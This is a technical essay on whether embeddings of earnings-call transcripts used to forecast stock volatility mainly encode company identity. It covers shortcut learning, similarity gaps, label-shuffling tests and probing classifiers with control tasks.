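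### Why training may settle on the simpler cue

The best predictor would use both identity and news, but training doesn't always produce it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that in one artificial problem a network learns the simple cue first, and that the cue then keeps it from learning the real signal.

In this problem, each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The correct label depends only on the first two numbers: it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, because each of its values is equally common with both labels, so the network has to combine the two. The third number is the shortcut, which the network can use directly because it equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are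 noise.

The network has two layers and trains on fresh examples at every step, so it can't overfit by memorising them. At first, the weights for the shortcut and the signal both grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but those for the shortcut have a much larger head start. Soon the network classifies nearly all the typical examples correctly by the shortcut alone. The great majority of examples are then classified with confidence and contribute almost nothing to later updates, so the weights for the signal nearly stop growing. If λ is small enough, then after training for as long as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, the network is almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't.

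The proof holds only if λ shrinks towards zero as d grows. With a larger, fixed λ, the exceptions keep producing errors that the shortcut can't remove. In simulations of this case with d = 100, some of the network's units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary.

Real embeddings differ greatly from this setting. Their coordinates are not independent signs, and a sentence about grounded aircraft probably changes several of them in a way that even a linear predictor could partly use. The XOR rule also always gives the right label, whereas nobody knows how much of the quarterly remainder in volatility a perfect reader of the call could forecast.

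The difference in loss matters most for the comparison. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learns a yes-or-no label, and its updates shrink once its predictions are confident. Yu and colleagues' predictor forecasts a number, presumably by minimising squared error, which would keep its updates proportional to the remaining error. Knowing every company's level exactly would remove only A/(A + E), or about a quarter, of the squared error in DEC. The other three-quarters would continue to drive training, so identity should not block a content signal the way the shortcut blocks XOR.

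The result is more relevant to the order of learning, because it adds to the suspicion that training on DEC was too short for the predictor to learn more than identity. Identity is a simple cue to learn from a 3,072-dimensional embedding, because a linear function can assign a separate level to each of 90 well-separated groups of vectors. The predictor may learn those levels first, but this is a conjecture until someone trains it for longer and measures what it learns at each stage.

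### When relying on identity is an error

Whether a predictor should use identity depends on its purpose. A risk manager who needs next quarter's volatility for 90 familiar companies has good reason to use it. With 19 past calls per company, the expected error under the model is 0.24 for a company average, compared with 0.30 for the overall mean. But the manager would waste money on transcripts and embeddings if a table of company averages were accurate enough.

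The same forecasts become misleading when someone cites them as evidence that calls contain useful news. To support that claim, the text model has to beat a predictor that has the same information about company identity. Beating STPEV narrowly would not be enough, because in DEC the best compromise between company and overall averages should beat STPEV by about 0.004 without any text, and a network can learn that compromise.

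Exact identity does not help predict outcomes for a company outside the training data, and a predictor that relies on it may do worse than the overall mean. Suppose the predictor treats the new company as the most similar company in the training data, and the two companies' levels have a correlation of ρ. Even if the training company's level is known exactly, the expected error is E + 2A(1 − ρ), which is below the overall mean's error of A + E only if ρ is greater than one-half. Averaging over m equally similar companies lowers this threshold to 1/(m + 1), or one-ninth for eight companies. Lasting attributes can therefore make forecasts for new companies reasonable if the predictor has learned them from many companies. Testing this requires a company-disjoint split, which keeps the test companies out of training.

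Relying on identity is most harmful when a familiar company has just changed. If the spread of its returns doubles, the logarithm of its volatility rises by 0.69. A forecast that averages 19 earlier values misses the whole rise, which adds 0.69², or 0.48, to the usual expected squared error of 0.24. After four quarters at the new level, 19 of the 23 values in the average are still old ones, and the added error is still 0.33. A call that explained the change would be most valuable then, but a predictor that used the call only to recognise the company would repeat the old forecast. Because such changes are rare, the failure may barely affect the average error across all companies.

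For some purposes, an embedding should capture lasting attributes. Vamvourellis and colleagues wanted to find companies with similar businesses, which analysts need when they compare valuations or spread risk. They used only the business description section of 2,590 annual reports for 2022. New content would be a distraction in this task. Recognition alone would be useless too, because an embedding that only told companies apart wouldn't show which ones are alike.

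They trained a classifier on 80% of the reports to infer each company's industry from its embedding, and tested it on the rest. Each company has only one report, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising a company from training and has to use features that companies share. They also report that companies with similar embeddings tend to have correlated share returns.

The results from one of their models need more caution. They fine-tuned it on 5,180 pairs of descriptions, labelled by whether the two companies were in the same industry. That is exactly two pairs for each of the 2,590 companies, which suggests that the fine-tuning included the test companies and information about their industries. The general-purpose embeddings don't have this problem.

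### Forecasts for companies with almost no history

The older benchmarks are EC, with 559 calls from 2017, MAEC-15, with 765 from 2015, and MAEC-16, with 1,400 from 2015 and 2016. Few of their test companies have much history in the training data, so a table of company averages should be nearly useless. Yet embedded summaries of the calls forecast volatility considerably better than the overall average did. Yu and colleagues also computed the two averages with about five extra years of price history, giving them about 20 past values per test company. The table gives the MSE over the usual four windows.

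| | EC | MAEC-15 | MAEC-16 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier calls per test company | 1.59 | 0.61 | 0.77 | |
| PEV | 0.399 | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.311 |
| STPEV | 0.349 | 0.301 | 0.271 | 0.307 |
| OpenAI, full transcript | 0.339 | 0.319 | 0.235 | 0.298 |
| Gemini, summary | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.258 |
| PEV, longer history | 0.367 | 0.283 | 0.229 | 0.293 |
| STPEV, longer history | 0.296 | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.257 |

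The summaries have a mean error of 0.258, well below PEV's 0.311. This is almost equal to the error of company averages that use the longer history, which the network never had. Most of the gain over PEV comes from EC, where the error falls by 0.124. The error falls by 0.037 on MAEC-15 and not at all on MAEC-16.

Recognising the companies can't explain gains of this size. The rows with the longer history imply an A of roughly 0.085 and an E of 0.28 for EC. With 1.59 earlier calls per company, even the best weighting of the company and overall averages would lower the error by only about 0.03, a quarter of the actual gain. For MAEC-15 the limit is about 0.01, compared with a gain of 0.037. These figures are rough, but both limits are far below the actual gains.

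Lasting attributes are a better candidate. The training and validation data for EC include more than 240 companies, enough for a network to learn that utilities are usually calm and small drug developers are not. It could then make a sensible forecast for a company it had never seen. MAEC-16 offers some support for this explanation, because the text seems to have helped most where a company's usual level mattered most. The summaries clearly beat PEV only in the thirty-day window (0.109 against 0.139), where the longer company histories also helped most (0.103). In the three-day window, company histories did much worse than PEV and the summaries hardly differed from it.

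News seems less likely to explain the gain. Yu and colleagues kept the older datasets' faulty timing in this comparison, so the target leaves out the first reaction to the 64% to 69% of releases that came out before the market opened.

The influence of the language models' training data is harder to rule out. The calls date from 2015 to 2017, years before the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini ended. What Gemini learned in training about a company's business or later history could have affected what it put in a summary. The full transcripts, which no language model had rewritten, beat PEV only on EC, and by about half as much as the summaries did. But a good summary might also help by stating the company's business and condition more plainly than the transcript does.

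Brini's study avoids the problem of later knowledge because each encoder was trained only on text from before the year it was tested on. One forecast averages the outcomes that followed the 50 most similar earlier calls by other companies. The forecast's rank correlation with the next earnings surprise was 0.048, which is weak but statistically significant. Because the forecast excludes the company's own past calls, the signal must come from something companies share, either lasting attributes or news that affects several of them.

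The random vectors, which Yu and colleagues used only on DEC, could help separate these explanations for EC. Giving each industry its own random vector would let the network identify only which companies share an industry. If the resulting error matched the summaries' 0.275, industry alone would be enough to explain the summaries' advantage.

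## Same-company similarity above overall similarity: what it shows

Yu and colleagues argue that embeddings mainly capture company identity, partly because calls from the same company have more similar embeddings than calls overall. This comparison needs no predictor or volatility data and works for any texts with group labels, so it is a natural first test. They found a large difference, but it is weak evidence about what a predictor relies on.

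### Two averages

Within-group similarity for DEC is each call's average cosine similarity with calls from the same company, averaged over all 1,800 calls. Overall similarity is the same measure, except that it compares each call with every call in the dataset.

| Embedding | Within-group similarity | Overall similarity | Gap | Share of variance between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, full transcript | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.67 |
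| Gecko, full transcript | 0.958 | 0.865 | 0.093 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, summary | 0.920 | 0.685 | 0.235 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, task-specific | 0.929 | 0.724 | 0.205 | 0.74 |
| Gemini, summary | 0.931 | 0.713 | 0.218 | 0.76 |
| Gemini, task-specific | 0.918 | 0.728 | 0.190 | 0.70 |
| Random(Ticker) | 1.000 | 0.752 | 0.248 | 1.00 |
| Random(All) | 0.765 | 0.753 | 0.012 | 0.05 |

The two similarities are Yu and colleagues' figures. The last two columns are not in their paper and come from the arithmetic below. The OpenAI figures appear in the paper as 0.9 and 0.7, which are probably 0.90 and 0.70 with the trailing zeros dropped, as elsewhere in the paper. If they were rounded to one decimal place instead, the OpenAI share could be from about 0.40 to 0.86.

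### What the gap measures

The gap has an exact meaning if all vectors have length 1. Most embedding models already produce such vectors. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) found that 28 of the 29 models it checked do. Rescaling the other models' vectors to length 1 doesn't change their cosine similarities. The cosine similarity of two length-1 vectors is their dot product, xᵢ · xⱼ.

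Suppose a company has n calls. Averaging the dot products over all n² pairs, including each call with itself, gives

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ = m_c · m_c = ‖m_c‖²

where m_c is the average of the company's n vectors. The mean similarity within a group is therefore the squared length of the group's mean vector. If all the calls point the same way, the mean vector has length 1. The more they scatter, the more they cancel out and the shorter it gets.

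Let W be the within-group similarity, which is the average of ‖m_c‖² over companies with equal numbers of calls. Let T be the overall similarity, which by the same reasoning is ‖m‖², where m is the mean of all the vectors in the dataset. The total variance of the embeddings is their mean squared distance from m. Since each vector has length 1, this is 1 − T. The variance between companies is the mean squared distance of the company means from m, which is W − T. The remaining 1 − W is the spread of each company's calls around the company's own mean. So

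share of variance between companies = (W − T) / (1 − T)

For the OpenAI embeddings, the share of variance that lies between companies is (0.9 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about two-thirds. The other third lies between different calls by the same company. By the rough estimate from the forecasting errors, only about a quarter of the variance in DEC's volatility lies between companies, so the embeddings separate the companies much more sharply than the target does.

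### Two traps in the averages

Random(All) gives every call its own random vector, so calls from the same company should be no more alike than any others. Yet the average similarity in the table is 0.765 within companies and 0.753 overall. This is probably because the within-company average includes comparisons of each call with itself, which always have a similarity of 1. If the other 19 comparisons average 0.753, the result is (1 + 19 × 0.753)/20 = 0.765, which matches the reported figure. Self-comparisons have almost no effect on the overall average because they make up only one in 1,800 comparisons. The appendix describes comparison groups of 19 and 1,799 calls, which would exclude self-comparisons, but the reported numbers fit only if they are included.

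With self-pairs in both averages, embeddings that contain no information about the company have an expected between-company share of

(G − 1) / (N − 1)

for G companies and N calls. In DEC that is 89/1,799, or 0.05, which matches the Random(All) row. The effect is small only because DEC has 20 calls per company. The older EC dataset has 559 calls by 272 companies, so the chance level there is 271/558, or 0.49. A researcher who found that half the variance in EC lay between companies would have found nothing.

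The overall average also includes pairs from the same company, which makes the gap smaller. In DEC, only one pair in 90 is of this kind, and leaving these pairs out lowers the OpenAI average from 0.700 to 0.698. But in a dataset with three such companies, they would be a third of all pairs. Overall similarity would rise to 0.765 and the gap would shrink from 0.200 to 0.135, although the companies would be just as distinct.

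A cleaner comparison uses two averages that share no pairs of calls. W′ is the mean similarity between different calls by the same company, and B is the mean similarity between calls by different companies. The quantity (W′ − B)/(1 − B) is expected to be zero for uninformative embeddings, however many companies there are. It is about 0 for Random(All), 0.65 for OpenAI's embeddings of the full transcripts, and 0.75 for those of Gemini's summaries. So neither trap explains away the result for DEC.

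### Why raw cosines don't compare across models

Random(All) has an overall similarity of 0.753, higher than the 0.700 of the OpenAI embeddings, even though its vectors aren't based on any text. This is probably because the random numbers all lie between 0 and 1, and vectors with only positive coordinates point in the same general direction. If the numbers are spread evenly over that range, the expected cosine is close to the square of their mean divided by the mean of their squares, (1/2)²/(1/3) = 0.75.

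Text embeddings crowd together in a similar way, often pictured as a narrow cone of vectors pointing in roughly the same direction from the origin. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, examines this problem in the vectors that language models assign to words in context. If one word's vectors in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95, but the vectors of randomly chosen words have an average similarity of 0.99, then the uses of that one word are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average similarity of random words before interpreting a result.

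More recent embedding models also crowd, but to different degrees. Ren and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 models. The length of the mean vector, which would be close to zero if the embeddings pointed equally in all directions, ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. By the formula above, squaring these lengths gives the average cosine between random sentences, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.74. Whether a similarity of 0.7 is remarkable therefore depends on the model. The researchers deliberately added models with long mean vectors, so their selection probably overstates how common strong crowding is.

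Even a single model's baseline can change. When Ren and colleagues put an instruction to classify the text before every sentence, the length of one model's mean vector rose from 0.849 to 0.926, which corresponds to a rise in average similarity from 0.72 to 0.86. The sentences themselves were unchanged. Ren and colleagues cite work that traces crowding to self-attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different words, but they don't settle where the mean vector in embedding models comes from.

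Subtracting a baseline does not make gaps comparable across models, because crowding also compresses the differences between texts. Suppose a component shared by all texts makes up a fraction s of each vector's squared length and is at right angles to everything else. A cosine that would otherwise be c becomes s + (1 − s)c. The gap W − T and the quantity 1 − T are then both multiplied by 1 − s, so their ratio, the between-company share, stays the same. Gecko's gap of 0.093 is less than half of OpenAI's 0.200, but their shares are almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.67.

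The between-company share corrects for a common direction but not for uneven spread around it. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that average cosine doesn't measure how evenly vectors use the available directions either, and that very uneven embeddings need not form a narrow cone. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between any two word vectors in the language models studied. If one such dimension differed between companies for a trivial reason, such as the typical length of their calls, it could produce a large between-company share almost by itself.

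This is probably a smaller problem for models built to produce text embeddings. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets. Rank-based measures did better than cosine when a few directions held most of the variance, but removing those directions nearly eliminated the advantage. Cosine was the best choice when variance was spread evenly, as in the fine-tuned embedding models commonly used for search. Yu and colleagues studied models of this general type but don't report how the variance is spread.

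### From a large gap to a shortcut

To conclude from these averages that a predictor relies on company identity, one has to accept four claims:

1. Calls by the same company are more alike than calls in general.
2. They are alike because the embeddings encode which company is speaking.
3. Differences between companies take up most of the variance, so identity is the main thing the embeddings encode.
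4. A predictor relies mainly on whatever takes up most of the variance.

The similarity table shows that a company's calls are more alike than calls overall, but not why. An embedding model that ignored every name and habit of speech would still place an airline's calls close together because of their subject, so a good model should show a gap. Random(All) can't separate identity from subject matter, because it removes both.

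Yu and colleagues explain the gap between same-company and overall similarity by the repetitiveness of calls. Researchers could test this by analyzing managers' presentations, which are typically scripted, separately from the question-and-answer sections. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) reports that the question-and-answer sections of different calls are less alike than the presentations. If repeated scripts produce the gap, the between-company share should be clearly smaller for the answers alone. If it is about the same, the company's business or its managers' way of speaking is a better explanation.

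Whether company identity is the main thing an embedding captures also depends on the other texts in the collection. The companies in DEC differ widely. In a dataset of 90 banks, the overall similarity would be higher and the between-company share lower, even if each bank's embeddings were unchanged.

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues clustered OpenAI embeddings of the full transcripts together with those of the four kinds of language-model summary. The three main clusters were full transcripts, ordinary summaries and task-specific summaries, and the companies formed only smaller clusters inside them. By the same reasoning, those embeddings would primarily capture text type, but nobody would conclude that a volatility forecast depends on the type of text.

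The claim that a predictor relies most on the directions with the most variance is the weakest of the four. Suppose one direction in the OpenAI embeddings indicates bad news and holds 1% of the variance. The total variance is 0.3, so the variance along this direction is 0.003 and its standard deviation is about 0.055. A linear predictor can multiply the value by 18 to bring its standard deviation to about 1. If the predictor gives no weight to the other directions, the large differences between companies along them don't affect its forecasts.

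The 67% of variance between companies is also spread over many directions, up to 89 for ninety company means. That leaves an average of 0.75% of the total variance per direction, less than the invented news direction has. A few directions, such as one separating banks from software companies, probably hold much more than the average.

Experiments with small, controlled tasks confirm that the variance a feature explains is a poor guide to its importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) measures how strongly a feature shows up in a network by the fraction of variance that a linear regression on the feature explains. If the feature is the company label, with a separate indicator for each company, this fraction equals the between-company share. In an example from *Representation biases* (2025), a network has to compute one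 easy and one hard feature, and its last layer makes the same kind of yes-or-no classification for both. The easy feature explains over 50% of the variance just before that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. A researcher who judged by variance would conclude that the network hardly uses the hard feature, although the network's output depends on both.

Variance affects how fast a predictor learns. In linear regression trained by plain gradient descent, the error along a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as many steps to shrink by the same factor. A short training run therefore favours the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and training on DEC was short. The large share of variance between companies makes reliance on company identity more likely in that study, but doesn't prove it.

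Random(Ticker) shows that the connection is weak. All of its variance lies between companies, yet in 2021 its forecasts followed the company averages less closely than the forecasts from any transcript embedding did.

A small gap would not rule out a shortcut either. If one direction with 1% of the variance had a distinct value for each company, the between-company share of variance could be close to chance, but a flexible predictor could still use that direction to look up each company's average.

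### Comparisons within an industry and a quarter

Better comparison groups can show what makes a company's calls similar, though they still can't show what a predictor uses. One option is to compare calls by the same company with calls by other companies in the same industry. Let S be the mean similarity between calls from the same sector, averaged over all calls. The between-company share then splits into two parts:

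(W − T)/(1 − T) = (S − T)/(1 − T) + (W − S)/(1 − T)

The part with S − T is the variance between sectors, and the part with W − S is the variance between companies in the same sector. If S were 0.80 for the OpenAI embeddings (an invented figure), each part would be 0.33. Half of the apparent company identity would then be sector, a lasting attribute. Yu and colleagues have the sector labels for this calculation but don't report it.

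Sorting the 90 companies into 11 groups at random would on average place 10/89, or about 11%, of the between-company variance between the groups, so the share for the real sectors has to be higher than that to show a sector effect. Sector labels are also crude. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* finds that, for some operating and risk characteristics, a firm's ten nearest neighbours by news embedding resemble it more than the other firms in its official industry do. Some of the variance within a sector may therefore still reflect attributes that companies share, such as size or a particular line of business.

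Calls from the same quarter may resemble each other because they discuss the same events, such as the pandemic in spring 2020. DEC is well suited to measuring this because every company has exactly one call per quarter. If Q is the mean similarity between calls from the same quarter, the share of variance between quarters is (Q − T)/(1 − T), with a chance level of 19/1,799, or 0.01. For the OpenAI embeddings, the company accounts for 0.67 of the variance. Subtracting the quarter's share from the other 0.33 gives the share specific to one company in one quarter. This includes chance differences in wording as well as the company's own news, so it is an upper limit on the share due to that news.

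The time between calls can also help show where the similarity comes from. If a company's call from early 2019 is as similar to its call from late 2023 as to the next quarter's, the similarity comes from things that hardly change, such as the company's name and business. If similarity declines steadily as the calls get further apart, part of it comes from matters that last several quarters, such as a merger or a parts shortage. The within-group average can't distinguish these cases because it weights pairs of calls three months apart the same as pairs almost five years apart.

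### Shuffled labels

A label-shuffling test shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. The test randomly reassigns the company labels to the 1,800 embeddings, with 20 calls per label, and recomputes the within-group similarity. Overall similarity stays the same because it doesn't depend on the labels. Repeating this many times, say 999, gives the range of values to expect when the labels are unrelated to the embeddings. For the OpenAI embeddings, the shuffled values should average 0.7 + 0.049 × 0.3, or about 0.715, compared with 0.900 for the real labels.

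Shuffling is a better control than random vectors because it keeps the real embeddings, including their crowding and uneven spread. Self-pairs don't bias the comparison, because they raise the real and shuffled averages alike. If none of the 999 shuffles reaches the real value, the probability of such a result by chance is at most 1 in 1,000. But with 1,800 calls, even a tiny difference would pass this test, so the size of the difference is more informative than the probability.

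Shuffling company labels only between calls from the same sector keeps the differences between sectors but breaks the link to the individual company. If the real same-company similarity is still higher than the shuffled values, the sector can't fully explain it. Restricting the shuffle to the same quarter as well gives each shuffled "company" one call per quarter, as in the real data. Unlike the shuffle in *More Mentions, Less Information?*, this one removes the company's identity and keeps the daily content.

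### Nearest-neighbour retrieval

Average similarity can be a poor guide to how well an embedding identifies individual companies. A bank's calls might be far more similar to each other than to calls in general, but each might still be closest to a call by a rival bank. Nearest-neighbour retrieval tests for this by finding the most similar other call in the dataset for each call and checking whether it comes from the same company. A random guess would be right 19 times in 1,799, or about 1% of the time.

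The result doesn't depend on how similar the embeddings are overall, because a component that all the vectors share equally changes the cosines but not their order. Success rates for different models are therefore easier to compare than raw similarities. Some texts are still close to almost everything and turn up as neighbours too often. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* corrects for this when identifying similar firms. It takes each firm's median similarity to all other firms, averages the two medians for a pair, and subtracts the result from the pair's cosine.

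Limiting the candidates to the same sector makes the search harder. In a sector with eight companies, a random guess would be right 19 times in 159, or 12%. A much higher rate would show that the embeddings can tell close competitors apart, which they could not do from the sector's vocabulary alone.

The same method can be used to test whether the embeddings reflect news, by excluding all of the company's own calls from the search and counting how often the nearest remaining call comes from the same quarter. Chance would give 89 in 1,780, or 5%. A rate well above that would suggest that the embeddings reflect events affecting several companies at once, although a passing mention of the date could produce the same result. Deleting dates and the names of quarters from the transcripts before embedding them would remove the most obvious date cues.

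## Probes: what can be read out of an embedding

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as training a classifier to predict a property from a model's representations. The probe learns how much weight to give each coordinate, so it can find a property that changes an embedding only slightly. Cosine similarity can miss such a property because it depends mostly on the directions in which embeddings vary most. Earnings calls need separate probes for the two properties that matter, the company's identity and the call's new content.

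### A probe that names the company

With DEC, a researcher could train a probe on the 1,440 calls from 2019 to 2022 and test it on the 360 calls from 2023. The embeddings stay fixed throughout. For each company c, the probe computes a score from a call's embedding x:

s_c = w_c · x + b_c

With OpenAI's embeddings, w_c is a list of 3,072 weights, and b_c is a constant. The probe is called linear because it only multiplies and adds. Training adjusts the weights to raise the right company's score above the others. For each call from 2023, the probe predicts the company with the highest score. Random guessing would be right one time in 90, or 1.1%.

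The embedding has more coordinates than there are training calls, so a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Accuracy on the training calls therefore doesn't show what the embedding contains. A penalty on large weights reduces this overfitting. The researcher can choose the penalty's strength by training on calls from 2019 to 2021 and checking accuracy on calls from 2022.

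To do well on later calls, the probe has to rely on cues that last. A random split could put one call about a merger in the training set and another in the test set, and the probe could then identify the company from the merger. The probe can't be tested on held-out companies, because it can only predict companies that were in its training data.

Yu and colleagues don't report such a probe, but it would probably do well. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar probe, which identifies the person or thing a name refers to. The probe reaches F1 scores of around 0.9 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), even with vectors reduced to 20 dimensions. But those vectors represent single mentions inside a language model, and an embedding of a whole call could retain less information about the name.

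### Comparison with a bag of words

A bag-of-words probe is the same classifier trained on word counts instead of embeddings, usually with less weight on words that occur in many documents (TF-IDF). It should identify companies almost perfectly, because managers say the company's name and mention its products. If the embedding probe does equally well, that shows only that the embedding has kept information already obvious from the words.

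General-purpose embeddings may keep less information about an author's style than word counts do. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on writing style. One task was to find other texts by the same author in a large pool, scored by mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, here multiplied by 100). TF-IDF counts of short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech scored 50.95. The general-purpose models E5-large-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 49.91 and 35.17, while LUAR-CRUD, a model trained to recognise authors, scored 77.64. The task doesn't train a probe on the authors, so a probe might find more in the same vectors.

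The *Federalist Papers*, a set of American political essays from the 1780s, are a classic test of authorship attribution. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) compares several ways of identifying who wrote them. A small model of the essays' topics, combined with a tree-based classifier, did better on unseen texts than general-purpose embeddings from large language models.

A study has to control for vocabulary to find out whether embeddings capture identity beyond the words themselves. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) used pairs of search queries about the same news article, one leaning left and one leaning right, and health questions in two dialects, White Mainstream English and African American Language. Linear probes on the embeddings of four search models recovered political lean with an F1 of about 85% and dialect with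 an F1 of about 99%. At most layers, these probes outperformed a probe on the models' input vectors, which represent each token without its context.

The high scores may partly reflect how Tang and colleagues made the queries. A language model wrote the political ones, and software converted the health questions from one dialect to the other. A probe could therefore detect traces of these methods as well as the signals that real users give. The researchers acknowledge such artefacts and tested search results for real queries, but ran the probes only on the artificial ones.

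### When the probe learns the task itself

The main objection to probes is that researchers may credit the embedding with what a powerful probe learned itself. If the vectors preserve the whole input in some form, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this.

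Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The probe received each word's vector from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and used it for all the word's occurrences, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

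| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Its high score on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that the vectors represent grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the usual way to restrain such probes, but it didn't help.

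Comparing vectors by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which look better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to recognise. A content probe could likewise score higher because an embedding makes the company easy to recognise.

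*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task because it is unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same random tag, so the best model simply memorises words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the vectors, so a probe scores worse if it needs many examples or complicated weights.

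*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels prevent a probe from getting help from the vectors. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task of the same kind, although other tests had suggested that this probe could learn little by itself. The vectors contain each word's identity, which alone determines its random tag, so they can help the probe even though they don't contain the tags. This objection is especially important for earnings calls, where the corresponding identity is the company's, which researchers want to detect.

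### Random labels for calls, not companies

The most direct way to copy the control task would be to give each company a random label that all its calls share. For the probe that predicts company identity, this would only rename the companies, so its accuracy would stay the same and its selectivity would be zero, whether or not the embeddings contain identity.

The same control would mislead a researcher who probes for new content, such as whether the company cut its guidance (its own forecast of future results). Suppose we randomly label half the companies "cut" and the other half "no cut". A probe that can identify companies from their embeddings can learn these labels from past calls and predict them almost perfectly for later ones. It might predict the real cuts less accurately, so its selectivity would be negative even if it detects real news in the calls.

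Researchers should therefore assign random labels to individual calls. A probe may memorise the labels in the training set, but its accuracy on later calls, which also have random labels, should be no better than chance. Higher accuracy would indicate a fault in the test, such as the same transcript appearing in both the training and test sets.

A more useful control shuffles the real labels among each company's own calls, separately in the training and test sets. Each company has as many cuts as before, but they now fall on random calls. The probe's score on these shuffled labels shows how well it can do just by identifying companies that often cut their guidance.

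That gain can be large. Suppose a probe predicts whether a company's earnings beat analysts' forecasts, and half the companies beat them in 90% of quarters and the other half in 50%. A probe that only distinguishes the two groups would have an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It would also score 0.74 on the shuffled labels. So an AUC of 0.74 on the real labels would be no evidence that a probe uses information about a particular quarter's results.

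Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both kinds of control on a different problem. They took internal vectors from a language model as it wrote out its reasoning and inserted them into a run where it had to answer immediately. They then used a linear probe to predict which vectors would lead to a correct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning did so more often, so the probe could have relied on a vector's position in the reasoning, much as a content probe might rely on the company.

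For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.836. Assigning one random label to each position lowered it to 0.615, and shuffling the real labels among vectors at the same position lowered it to 0.552. Position alone therefore explains little of the probe's success. *Represented but misread* (2026) also shuffles labels within groups of texts from the same source, and it keeps whole groups out of training. A content probe for earnings calls can also keep whole companies out of training, since it doesn't have to name the company.

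### Subtracting the company average

Another way to look for new content is to remove each company's average vector before training the probe. The target should be something that the call clearly reveals, such as a guidance cut, which a person could usually find in the transcript. Volatility is a poor target because calls may contain little information about it.

For company c in quarter q, the new input is

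z(c, q) = x(c, q) − m_c, with m_c = (1/n_c) Σ x(c, q′)

where the sum runs over the company's n_c training calls only. Suppose Northgate Air, the invented airline, has three training calls at (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 0). Their average is (5, 0), so a new call at (5, −3) becomes (0, −3). The coordinate that identified the company is now zero, and what remains is how this call differs from the usual one.

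If the average included the test calls, subtracting it would remove some of the news that the probe is supposed to find. A forecaster at the start of 2023 also could not have calculated that average.

A smaller bias remains because each training call, unlike a test call, is included in its company's average. This makes the training differences slightly too short. Multiplying them by n_c/(n_c − 1) corrects this, and gives the same result as subtracting the average of the company's other training calls from each training call. With 16 training calls, the factor is 16/15.

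Researchers have used the same subtraction to remove language identity from multilingual models. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) subtracts each language's average vector from the vectors of its sentences. The method assumes a vector is the sum of a part for the language and a part for the meaning. Features that appear in nearly every sentence, such as common function words, dominate the average, while the varying meanings mostly cancel out. *SHIFT* (2026) uses the subtraction as a baseline for multilingual search.

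The assumption is only approximately true for companies. An airline may cut its guidance because of fuel costs and a bank because of bad loans, and these cuts could move the two embeddings in different directions. A single linear probe trained on all companies finds only what the cuts have in common. The subtraction may also leave some identity information behind, for instance if one company's calls vary more than another's, or if a company has changed since the training period. Rerunning the company-naming probe on the new vectors would reveal some of what remains.

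The date is another possible shortcut. If many companies cut their guidance in spring 2020, the probe could succeed by detecting talk of the pandemic. Computing the AUC only from pairs of calls in the same quarter prevents the probe from scoring well this way.

### Companies outside the training data

A company that was not in the training set has no training average. If it has held earlier calls, the researcher can average those, because computing the average requires only their text, not their outcomes. If it has none, the best substitute is the average of training companies in the same industry. Subtracting this average removes the industry's vocabulary but leaves everything that distinguishes the company from its competitors, so results for companies without earlier calls belong in a separate row.

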